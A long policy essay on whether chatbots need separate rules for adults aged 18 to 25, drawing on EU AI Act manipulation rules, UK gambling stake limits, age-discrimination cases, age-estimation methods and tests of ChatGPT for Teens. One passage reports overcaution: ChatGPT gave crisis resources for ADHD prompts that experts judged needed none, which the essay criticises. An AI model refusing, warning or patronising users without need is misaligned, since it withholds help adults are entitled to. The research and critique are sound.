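Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that the company doesn't have to intend any of this, because the effect is enough. But according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines say that an AI system's persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system works transparently, allows free and informed consent and follows other relevant laws.

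The article doesn't limit "age" to people under 18. The guidelines' examples, as summarised by DLA Piper (2025), include a system that targets "young users" with addictive reward schedules to keep them dependent on an app, and one that targets older people with scams. The Commission may have had children in mind, but a court could read "young users" to include a 20-year-old, and the guidelines don't bind courts anyway.

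Young adults may find it difficult to meet the condition that the vulnerability must be due to age. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a 20-year-old it will be heartbroken if she goes to her evening class. She stays, fails the course and loses her scholarship. Her lawyers could probably show that the chatbot distorted her behaviour and that the harm was significant. But if the same messages work equally well on lonely 45-year-olds, the chatbot exploited her loneliness rather than her age.

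Her lawyers would need a direct comparison of a chatbot's effects on younger and older adults to prove otherwise, and researchers mostly lack one. The Polish election result might help a little, but it doesn't show what happens to people under 26. A student in severe poverty might have a better case on economic grounds.

A 20-year-old harmed by a chatbot may not need to rely on her age. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously distort behaviour and cause significant harm, whoever the victim is. Her lawyers would have to prove that the chatbot's technique was manipulative, but not that her age made her unusually vulnerable to it. Anyone who wants a new rule for young adults should therefore explain which harmful practices this ban would miss.

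### Speech, privacy and less safe alternatives

NetChoice calls California's design code a "sweeping Speech Code" and worries that companies will remove lawful material for fear of punishment. Some civil liberties groups partly agree. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed an earlier ruling against parts of the law that made companies judge which content might harm children, but added that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional. EPIC replies that NetChoice keeps challenging whole laws without analysing their effects in the detail the Supreme Court requires.

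The ACLU's distinction is useful for thinking about laws that cover young adults. American courts allow governments to restrict children's access to some material that adults have a right to see, and a 20-year-old has the same right as a 60-year-old. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing risky investments with people under 26 would therefore face a stronger objection than California's code does. A law about advertising profiles or memory settings would be easier to defend, whatever ages it covered.

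Design codes can also threaten the privacy they are meant to protect, because companies may collect more data, some of it intrusive, to identify children. The ICO acknowledges this risk and says companies should collect as little data as possible, use it only to check age and, where possible, get just a yes or no from an outside service. Companies can also avoid the problem by giving everyone the same protections. A special standard for ages 18 to 25 would make the problem worse, because companies would have to distinguish 24-year-olds from 27-year-olds as well as children from adults. They could avoid this only by applying the standard to everyone, and then it would no longer be specific to young adults.

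Strict rules could also drive people to less safe services. Allcott and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook or Instagram spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so people who found a chatbot frustrating would probably try another. Exemptions for small companies could make this more likely. The Children's Code applies to foreign companies that serve UK children, but the ICO can hardly investigate every app.

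How many people leave a service because of a rule probably depends on what the rule does. The ICO says it wants to protect children within the digital world rather than from it, and most of its standards leave the service available. Users have little reason to leave because advertising profiles are switched off, but a 20-year-old whose chatbot refuses to discuss her debts has good reason to try another. Since she is an adult, no parent or age check will stop her from opening an app with no safeguards.

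## Rules that treat adults under 25 differently, and laws against age discrimination

Design codes cover only people under 18, but a few other laws draw a line at 21 or 25. Of these, Britain's stake limit for online slot machine games comes closest to a distinct standard for young adults. People aged 18 to 24 can stake up to £2 a spin, and people aged 25 and over can stake up to £5. The £5 limit took effect on 9 April 2025 and the £2 limit on 21 May, according to *Online slots stake limit guidance* from the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator.

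### Why Britain chose £2 and £5

Britain previously had no legal limit on online stakes. Each spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, so a player can make up to 24 a minute. A 24-year-old can therefore now stake up to £48 a minute, compared with £120 for a 25-year-old. Players win much of this back, but they can lose a lot in a run of bad luck.

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to consultation* (2024) sets out the case for a lower limit. In the year to March 2023, 1% of people aged 16 to 24 were problem gamblers, compared with 0.3% of everyone surveyed. Young adults generally have less to lose, and many are managing money for the first time or living away from people who could help. The department also cited brain development and a 2021 study that linked problem gambling to suicide attempts at ages 16 to 24. That study questioned people only once, so it can't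 show which came first.

DCMS corrected its problem-gambling rate for ages 16 to 24 during the consultation and gave people two more weeks to respond (*A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain*, 2023). The corrected rate was 0.8%, while an older health survey put the rate at 1.0%.

Young adults didn't stake unusually large amounts either. Operators' records showed that 2.1% of players aged 18 to 24 staked over £2 on most of their spins, compared with 3.9% of older players. DCMS inferred that fast, high-stakes play worsens young adults' existing risk. The inference is plausible, but nobody had tested whether a £5 spin does more harm to a 22-year-old than to a 42-year-old.

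Newer figures show a large age gap in harm. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* includes nine questions about problems such as losing control, and counts a score of 8 or more out of 27 as problem gambling. In 2025, 10.4% of past-year gamblers aged 18 to 24 scored that high, compared with 4.0% of all past-year gamblers and 0.8% of those aged 75 and over. The new percentages are higher because they leave out people who don't gamble and because people admit to more problems in this survey than to an interviewer, not because problem gambling rose tenfold after 2023. The age gap can't be due simply to more young people gambling, because the percentages compare gamblers with other gamblers.

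The evidence for a line at exactly 25 is weaker. DCMS asked about a separate limit only for ages 18 to 24, so it never compared 25 with 21 or 30. The youngest age group in its main survey figures also ended at 24, which probably influenced the choice as much as brain science did.

The consultation received responses from 98 individuals and organisations. Of those who answered the question, 60% wanted a limit of £2 or less for young adults, but 34% wanted £2 for everybody, so support for a separate rule was lower than 60%. Opponents of separate limits called them discriminatory and feared that young players would move to illegal sites. Some operators said two limits would take over nine months to build.

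The department preferred a £5 limit for older adults because it thought this would lead fewer people to use illegal sites and wouldn't affect most players who come to no harm. Operators that couldn't tell which customers were under 25 would have to apply the £2 limit to everyone, much as companies unsure of their users' ages can apply the Children's Code to all of them.

### What has happened since 2025

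It is too early to say whether the £2 limit works. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, just before the limits began. Operators' takings from slots, after paying out winnings, rose 12% to £773 million. DCMS had expected the limits to reduce annual takings by about 5%, but the market might have grown faster without them. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, though some operators had changed how they measure sessions. These figures don't separate young adults from older ones.

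The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (GSGB)* (2026) found that problem-gambling scores were broadly stable between 2023 and 2025. But the survey covers all gambling, and the lower limit applied for only part of 2025. A proper evaluation is under way, and in *Evaluation update*, Sutcliffe (2026) promised a report by the end of 2026. NatCen, the research organisation running the evaluation, says in *Evaluation of the Gambling Act Review* that it includes diary studies in which people aged 18 to 24 record their gambling.

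Operators' records could provide a stronger test, because the limit rises from £2 to £5 on a player's 25th birthday, when little else about the player changes. If losses jump in the weeks after that birthday, and did not before 2025, the £2 limit is probably reducing them. This would show whether the limit works for 24-year-olds, but not whether it works better for them than it would for 45-year-olds.

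The regulator has also planned a second rule with a cutoff at 25, under which operators will have to check whether customers who deposit large sums are in financial difficulty. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets the threshold for the final stage at £750 in 24 hours for customers under 25 and £1,000 for older customers, after subtracting withdrawals. This treats young adults differently in a much milder way, since the check doesn't itself stop anyone from gambling.

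### Advertising, credit cards and tobacco

Britain's advertising codes forbid alcohol and gambling advertisements from giving a significant role to anyone who is, or looks, under 25. There are narrow exceptions, such as a betting site that pictures a 22-year-old footballer beside the odds on him. The rule mainly protects children, who might want to copy people only slightly older than themselves. It restricts who can appear in an advertisement, so a 20-year-old can still watch one. A similar rule could stop a betting company from giving its chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old student, and the company could follow it without knowing any user's age.

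In the United States, the Credit CARD Act of 2009 restricts credit cards for people under 21. They must show that they can make the payments from their own income or assets, or find someone aged 21 or over to share responsibility for the debt. Congress was responding to card companies that recruited students on campus, often with free gifts, and left some of them with debts they couldn't repay. Card companies must also consider whether older applicants can pay, but can count income those applicants have access to, such as a spouse's.

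The economists Peter Debbaut, Andra Ghent and Marianna Kudlyak later found that young cardholders were less likely than middle-aged ones to have a serious default. So Congress may have been wrong to think that young adults were the riskiest age group, even if it was right that some students were in trouble. The law was still fairly well targeted, because a 19-year-old with a steady job can get a card.

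Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in December 2019. Four years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had predicted that this change would eventually reduce smoking by about 12%. It expected the largest effect on people aged 15 to 17, who often get cigarettes from friends just old enough to buy them. The law therefore stops 20-year-olds from buying cigarettes partly to protect 16-year-olds. That reason hardly applies to chatbots, because a 16-year-old doesn't need an older friend to open an account.

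### Brain science in a Massachusetts murder case

Brain development played a larger part in *Commonwealth v. Mattis*, decided in January 2024. Sheldon Mattis was convicted of a murder committed when he was 18 and sentenced to life without parole. His co-defendant, who fired the gun, was 17 and could therefore seek parole. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had to decide whether to extend its ban on life without parole for juveniles to "emerging adults", which it defined as people aged 18 to 20.

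The court extended the ban on life without parole to people under 21 by four votes to three, citing brain science and "contemporary standards of decency", as reported in CommonWealth Beacon's *No life without parole for those under 21, SJC rules*. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg was among the experts in the case, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. A lower-court judge had found that 18- to 20-year-olds resemble 16- and 17-year-olds in their impulse control when they are emotional, and that they are more influenced by peers than people over 21 are. The first finding fits the experiment in which 18- to 21-year-olds showed less self-control while expecting an unpleasant noise. The second is harder to reconcile with Steinberg's own questionnaire study, in which resistance to peers hardly changed after 18.

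The case is a poor precedent for restricting what young adults can do, because the ruling took nothing away from them. It spared young offenders life without parole, the harshest sentence in Massachusetts, and gave them a chance to show that they had changed. It also applies only to people under 21, so even its reading of the science would not support a chatbot rule for 24-year-olds.

### Which conditions chatbots meet

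Apart from *Mattis*, each of these rules concerns a particular product, responds to a harm that researchers or officials had measured, and sets a limit that businesses can apply without much judgement. The businesses also already know the relevant age or can easily check it. Chatbots meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Online slots | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A specific product | One type of game from licensed operators | Companion apps and study assistants, but hardly general assistants |
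| A measured harm | Regular national survey, reported by age | No equivalent survey |
| A limit that is easy to apply | £2 a spin | Possible for advertising or reminders, difficult for flattery or tone |
| Age already verified | Required before anyone can gamble | Seldom for adults, though a university knows its students' ages |

The most serious gap is the lack of a measure of harm. A national survey could ask chatbot users of every age the same few questions each year, such as whether they had lost money on a chatbot's advice or felt unable to stop using it. If 10% of users under 25 reported serious harm and 4% of all users did, as with gambling, lawmakers would have a reasonable case for considering a separate rule. They would still need to ask whether that rule would reduce the harm.

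Verified age is also less reliable than the table suggests. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that, in a pilot of the new financial checks, some gambling operators had not properly verified the identity or age of high-spending customers. If licensed gambling companies sometimes fail to do this, a free chatbot that only asks for a date of birth will do worse.

### Objective justification in Britain

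A company that wants to treat young adults differently without a law requiring it may face a claim of age discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has protected adults of all ages from discrimination by businesses that serve the public since October 2012. A business discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of her age. Unlike direct discrimination by race or sex, this is lawful if the business can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Lawyers call this test objective justification. It comes down to four questions:

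1. Is the aim legitimate? Protecting customers' health usually is, but saving money is not enough by itself.
2. Does the age rule actually help to achieve it?
3. Could a milder or less discriminatory rule do the job?
4. Is the benefit large enough to outweigh the harm to the people treated worse?

DCMS relied on this test when it defended the £2 limit, arguing that young adults were at greater risk and would benefit particularly from lower stakes. Evidence about young adults as a group can also help a business meet the test, even if not every 20-year-old is at risk, provided the evidence is good and no milder rule would work.

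The Act also has exceptions. A business doesn't break it by doing what legislation requires, so slots operators can apply the £2 limit without justifying it themselves. Businesses may also give an age group better terms than usual, which is why discounts for pensioners are lawful. A chatbot company that set its own restriction on under-25s could use neither exception.

### Even a true generalisation

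California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, passed in 1959, is harder to satisfy. It entitles everyone to equal treatment by businesses "of every kind whatsoever". Age isn't on its list of protected characteristics, but the courts treat the list as examples and forbid arbitrary age discrimination too.

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018) shows how demanding laws against age discrimination can be. Allan Candelore alleged that the dating app Tinder charged people aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service, and younger people $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder replied that, according to its market research, younger users had less money. A trial judge accepted this reason and dismissed the case.

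The appeal court reversed the decision. Some people over 30 earn less than some people under 30, and the Act protects people as individuals. The court quoted an earlier ruling that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for turning away someone it doesn't fit. The court also said that the pursuit of profit could not excuse discrimination. It was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so it assumed that Candelore's allegations were true and did not find that Tinder had broken the law.

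A business can defend an age rule if a strong public policy supports it, and judges look for that policy in legislation. Bars may turn away children because the law forbids serving them alcohol. In *Lazar v. Hertz* (1999), a customer lost a challenge to a car rental company's refusal to rent to people under 25, because state law expressly allowed such companies to set minimum ages. But in *Javorsky v. Western Athletic Clubs* (2015), another appeal court upheld a health club's discount for people aged 18 to 29, although hardly any legislation supported it. The judges in *Candelore* called that case an outlier and declined to follow its reasoning.

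Under the reasoning in *Candelore*, research on age and influence would do little to help a chatbot company in California defend a rule that treats younger adults differently. Even if a large experiment proved that chatbots persuade people under 25 one and a half times as much as older people, on average, many 22-year-olds would still be harder to persuade than the typical 50-year-old, and each could object to a rule based on the average. The state legislature could change this by passing a law for young adults, which would supply the public policy that judges look for.

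### A refusal and an added safeguard

If the maker of a companion chatbot refused accounts to anyone under 25 because it feared lawsuits, a rejected 22-year-old in Britain could easily show that the company had treated her worse because of her age. The company's aim of preventing emotional dependence is legitimate, but it would struggle to show that the ban serves that aim, since the ChatGPT trial found more dependence among older participants. It would probably also fail to show that the ban is necessary, because it could instead refer users in danger to crisis services and suggest breaks to heavy users, whatever their age.

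The company would probably lose in California as well. Its ban rests on a generalisation about young adults, and no public policy obviously supports a cutoff at 25, since the state's law on companion chatbots gives extra protection only to minors. A successful claimant can recover at least $4,000 under the Unruh Act even if she lost no money, so excluding thousands of young adults could cost the company more than the lawsuits it was trying to avoid.

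Suppose the company accepts all adults, but after an hour of conversation the chatbot suggests a break to users under 25 and offers to help them contact a friend. They can turn this off in the settings. A British court might not regard this as less favourable treatment, and if it did, the company could justify such a mild measure much more easily than a ban. An older user might complain that he didn't get the reminder, but the company could argue that it was a benefit for one age group, like a pensioner's discount. If users under 25 couldn't turn the reminder off, that argument would be weaker and the company would need better evidence.

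The older user's complaint is stronger in California. In *Candelore*, the court treated a discount for the young as a surcharge on everyone else. A lonely 45-year-old could similarly argue that the company had denied him a useful feature because of his age. The court also suggested offering better terms on conditions that any customer could meet. The company could put the reminder in everyone's settings, or switch it on for anyone who talks to the chatbot for more than an hour.

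## How chatbots now estimate age and change their behaviour

To follow a rule for users under 25, a company has to find out which users are under 25, whereas it can add a break reminder to everyone's settings without knowing anyone's age. Several chatbot companies already sort users by age to protect children, and their experience shows how hard it would be to pick out young adults.

### What changes at 18

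In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, set clear expectations, and neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults.

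OpenAI turned these principles into a product in August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary ChatGPT with extra settings, filters and learning tools. When a pupil seems to want a quick homework answer, it suggests Study Mode, in which ChatGPT asks guiding questions. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

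When ChatGPT identifies a user as 18 or older, the user gets about a week's notice before these protections turn off, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The table compares the under-18 and adult versions, using OpenAI's help pages and *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

| Feature | Ages 13 to 17 | 18 and over |
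|---|---|---|
| Filter for sensitive content | On, and the user can't turn it off | Off, but the user can turn it on |
| Link to a parent's account | Optional, with quiet hours and some safety alerts | Ends, but the user can accept a new one |
| Advertisements | None | Possible |
| Use of chats to train models | On by default | On by default |

A 19-year-old gets the same defaults as a 60-year-old. The change at 18 is abrupt for pupils who are still at school. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode, but these stop applying when the pupil turns 18, even if their schoolwork has not changed.

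Adults can restore some protection themselves by turning the filter back on, linking to a parent again or adding a Trusted Contact for extra support. These options are open at any age, so a 20-year-old who knows about them can get some extra protection without a rule for her age group.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for protecting teenagers also apply after 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) mentions differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. In Steinberg's research, self-regulation was still improving at 19, though reported resistance to peer influence hardly changed after 18.

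Other companies have chosen different rules for minors:

- **Anthropic** requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. Some US states make app stores verify ages and share them with developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses this information to keep minors out. Other organisations can offer minors products that run on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic expects them to add safeguards such as age verification and content filters.
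- **Google** lets minors use Gemini with added filters. Google designed these to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming human emotions or playing a harmful character, and warns that they aren't perfect.
- **Meta** bars children under 13 from Meta AI, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026). Its treatment of older children caused a scandal in 2025, when Reuters reported that internal policies had permitted "sensual" conversations with minors, as Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) recounts.
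- **Character.AI** stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would also introduce a system to put users in the right age bracket. Under-18s can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

OpenAI's age setting has only two categories, so it has no tier for ages 18 to 25. The age limits described for the other four companies are also 13 or 18. On Character.AI, a user can go straight from no open-ended chats at 17 to the adult version at 18.

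### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. ChatGPT uses all four of the main ones.

| Method | What it takes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | An age or date of birth that the user enters | Users can lie |
| Document check | A government ID, often with a selfie | Some people have no ID or won't share it |
| Face estimation | A live photograph | The estimate can be several years out |
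| Inference from use | Topics of conversation, hours of use, account history | People of different ages can behave alike |

Asking users to state their age costs little and collects little personal data, but children often lie. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that listed them as an adult. A 20-year-old has no reason to lie to ChatGPT about her age now, but if OpenAI restricted what under-25s could do, she could avoid the restrictions by entering an earlier year of birth.

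An identity document is the only one of these methods that can reliably tell a 24-year-old from a 26-year-old, but it reveals much more than age. A company called Persona runs ChatGPT's age checks and may ask for a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Biometric Update reports that Roblox, Substack and Reddit also use Persona, so a security failure at Persona could affect users of many services.

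After US states required age checks on pornography sites, some users hid their location or moved to sites that ignored the law, according to Tech Policy Press. An adult who objected to showing a chatbot her passport could avoid its age check in the same ways.

Estimating age from a face requires no documents but is less accurate than checking them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a 2014 test. Newer programs are probably better, but an error of this size is large for an age group that spans seven years.

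The next table shows what a 3.1-year average error would mean for a chatbot with separate versions for teenagers, young adults and older adults. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the program is as likely to guess too old as too young, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 years.

| True age | Gets the version for under-18s | Gets the version for 18–24 | Gets the version for 25 and over |
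|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| 22 | 15% | 63% | 22% |
| 24 | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| 27 | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| 30 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Placing someone in the band from 18 to 24 is harder than placing them above or below a single threshold, because an error in either direction can put them outside the band. The program would give a 22-year-old the wrong version 37% of the time, even though she is near the middle of the band. If the only threshold were 18, it would be wrong about her 15% of the time. Across all ages from 18 to 24, it would place 57% of people correctly. With a single threshold at 25, it would place 79% of them correctly, because it could mistake a 20-year-old for a 16-year-old and still be right that she was under 25.

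Programs that estimate age from writing also have trouble telling neighbouring ages apart. In *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006), Jonathan Schler and colleagues trained a program to sort bloggers into teenagers, people in their twenties and people in their thirties or forties. It was right 76% of the time. It seldom confused teenagers with the oldest group, but it misclassified many of the oldest group as being in their twenties. Schler and colleagues had also made the task easier by leaving out bloggers aged 18 to 22 and 28 to 32. Modern language models are probably more accurate, but chatbots also have to estimate the ages of users in those ranges, who are the hardest to place.

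OpenAI's system estimates users' age from the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how long they have had an account and the age they gave. When the estimate is uncertain, users get the teenage version. A 19-year-old student who asks for help with essays late at night probably looks more like a 17-year-old than a 45-year-old office worker does. Young adults are therefore likely to get the teenage version by mistake more often than older adults.

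A 19-year-old misclassified as a minor can ask Persona to check her age. But if Persona estimates it from a selfie, it may misclassify her again because 19 is so close to 18, and she may need to show an ID. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how many young adults this affects.

### What each mistake would cost

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups. Suppose a general assistant has 1,000 adult users, 300 of them aged 18 to 24. Its classifier correctly identifies 80% of these young adults and wrongly labels 15% of the older users as young adults. These accuracy figures are invented for illustration.

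| True age | Flagged as 18–24 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| 25 and over | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 345 people, and 105 of them, or 30%, are too old. The harm to them depends on what the chatbot does differently. A longer explanation does them very little harm, but a refusal to discuss a lawful investment does much more.

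The classifier also misses 60 young adults, who don't get the safeguard. They won't be a random sample. The classifier may estimate that a 20-year-old who works full time and asks about childcare is 35, although she may have less money and support than the student it correctly identifies as a young adult.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on who uses the product. If only 100 of the 1,000 users were young adults, the same classifier would flag 80 of them and 135 older people, so most of its flags would be wrong. Most users of a university's study assistant are young adults, so a classifier is hardly necessary there.

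For the general assistant, the company must decide whether to give a safeguard to everyone, only to flagged users, or to nobody. Suppose each young adult who gets the safeguard gains 10 points and each older adult who gets it loses some.

| Cost to each older adult | Total benefit if everyone gets it | Total benefit if only flagged users get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | +2,650 | about +2,350 |
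| 5 points | −500 | +1,875 |
| 30 points | −18,000 | −750 |

If the safeguard makes each older adult worse off by 0.5 points, the company does best by giving it to everyone, because this reaches the 60 young adults whom the classifier misses. If each older adult loses 30 points, the company should give it to nobody. Sorting users is best only if that loss is between about 1 and 23 points, which is between a tenth and a little over twice the benefit to each young adult.

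Even this range overstates the case for sorting users by age, because the calculation leaves out the loss of privacy. It also assumes that the safeguard does nothing for older adults, though many safeguards would help them too.

### What testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

The best outside evidence on how an age-specific version works is an assessment the Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October 2026. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. Most of the test accounts gave an age between 13 and 17.

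Before testing began, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts to ChatGPT from accounts with a stated age of 13 and recorded what the replies contained.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
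| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants chatbots to catch at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because a miss can be fatal. The share of replies that gave a resource fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of only about six replies that could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, particularly for prompts about depression, where the share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3%.

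The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage version may not have caused the fall. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two explanations. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a version for one age group will be safer than the one it replaces.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true. If more teenagers in distress used ChatGPT that month, it could have displayed more hotlines in total while becoming less likely to name one in reply to any given message.

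OpenAI and the Institute also disagree about alerts to parents. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI objected that a new link takes about three hours to start working and that most of the testing may have finished before then, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute replied that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than three hours, but didn't say how many. OpenAI's objection weakens the test of alerts but doesn't affect the evidence about ChatGPT's replies.

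ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The Institute nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it.

The homework results are also relevant to young adults. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT suggested turning it on in 91% of tests, then completed the assignment every time. Pupils could also leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting a short tag from their message. The Institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried it was deliberate. A parent who wanted Study Mode enforced has reason to complain, but a suggestion that the user can ignore would suit a 20-year-old undergraduate quite well.

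Testers also examined whether ChatGPT could detect children on adult accounts. They opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and, posing as younger teenagers, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

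According to Fried, OpenAI says that its system is designed to wait for several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. Users get some extra protection in the meantime. The week-long test therefore ended about halfway through that period. Testers also wrote during school hours, when real 13-year-olds probably use ChatGPT less, and time of day is one of the signals. A longer test might have had a better result. But Fowler (2026), who works with the Institute, rightly says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version.

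The testers were imitating 13-year-olds, so the results don't show how ChatGPT treats real 19-year-olds. But they suggest that sorting young adults by age would be slow. If OpenAI's system needs more than a week to detect a 13-year-old who states her age, it would probably struggle to tell a 24-year-old from a 26-year-old by their questions about rent.

### How models respond when they know a user's age

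In that test, the language model picked up the user's age from the conversation, but the system that sorts accounts didn't act on it. A chatbot can therefore adapt its replies to someone who mentions being 20 without categorizing her account.

The strongest evidence that models adapt in this way concerns much younger users. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, created KIDBench, a test of how well replies suit children aged 7 to 11. They put 500 questions to 13 models in three ways:

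1. **No cue:** The question could come from anyone, such as "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?"
2. **Implied age:** The question includes a detail that suggests a child, such as praise for a school friend's funny-looking drawing.
3. **Stated age:** The question has no such detail, but an instruction tells the model that it is talking to a child aged 7 to 11.

Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. Without an age cue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implying a child's age raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating it raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

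These gains are large, but they partly reflect the scoring. Arif and colleagues judged every reply by how well it suited a child, so a good answer for an adult would score badly. They classed 88% of replies in the tests without a cue as a poor match for a child's stage of development, but in those tests the model had no reason to think it was talking to a child. The results show that models can change their style a great deal when they know a user's age, but not that this makes replies better for a 20-year-old.

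The share of replies with factual errors also rose, from 3.4% to 7.6%, when the question implied a child's age. Arif and colleagues' results don't establish why, but simplifying an answer can easily make it wrong. The benefit of simpler language may outweigh an occasional error for a child, but probably not for a 22-year-old who asks how interest on her student loan works.

Other tests of chatbots for young users include SproutBench, ChildSafe and KORA. SproutBench covers several stages of development but ends at 18, so it doesn't measure how models treat people just above that age.

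Models may not adjust to small differences in age. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17 and found no meaningful difference in ChatGPT's language, topics or complexity. People change quickly in adolescence, so if ChatGPT doesn't adjust to a four-year gap then, there is little reason to expect it to treat a 23-year-old differently from a 27-year-old unless OpenAI instructs it to.

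The opposite risk is that a chatbot becomes too cautious or talks down to young adults. Psychiatrists had judged that none of the Institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. Some of these replies may only have suggested a doctor, since the Institute counts medical professionals as a resource. Still, a 21-year-old who wants help planning her revision around her ADHD could reasonably feel patronised by such a reply. An adult who gets the teenage version by mistake and is told to talk to a trusted adult could feel the same way.

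Researchers could test for this by adapting KIDBench's method. They would ask the same questions with no stated age, a stated age of 20 and a stated age of 45, then compare how often the model refused, added warnings or suggested consulting a parent. If it refused to discuss a lawful investment 4% of the time when the stated age was 45 and 9% when it was 20, it would be applying a different standard to young adults, even if its developer had never intended one.

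A test for young adults would need different scoring from KIDBench, which rewards a model for directing a child to a safe adult when the situation calls for it. Unnecessary referrals and oversimplified answers should count as failures. People aged 18 to 25 should also rate some of the replies, since they can best judge whether an answer talks down to them.

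## Which behavioural standards a product for young adults would need

A chatbot's maker has to decide what treating young adults well means before anyone can test whether the chatbot does it. The maker could have it treat all adults alike, raise the standard for everyone, or keep some of the protections for teenagers until users are about 25.

### Three positions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defends treating all adults alike. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) gives the company's internal slogan as "Treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask it to and help them write stories in which a character dies by suicide, but should do neither for teenagers. When critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica a month later, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

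The best argument for this position is equal respect. The law lets a 20-year-old sign a lease, marry and vote, so a company that withholds lawful help from her overrules a decision that is hers to make. Treating adults alike also means the company only has to find out whether someone is over 18. But even Altman makes an exception for users in a mental-health crisis. Futurism quotes him as writing that OpenAI will treat them "very different from users who are not". This exception applies at any age.

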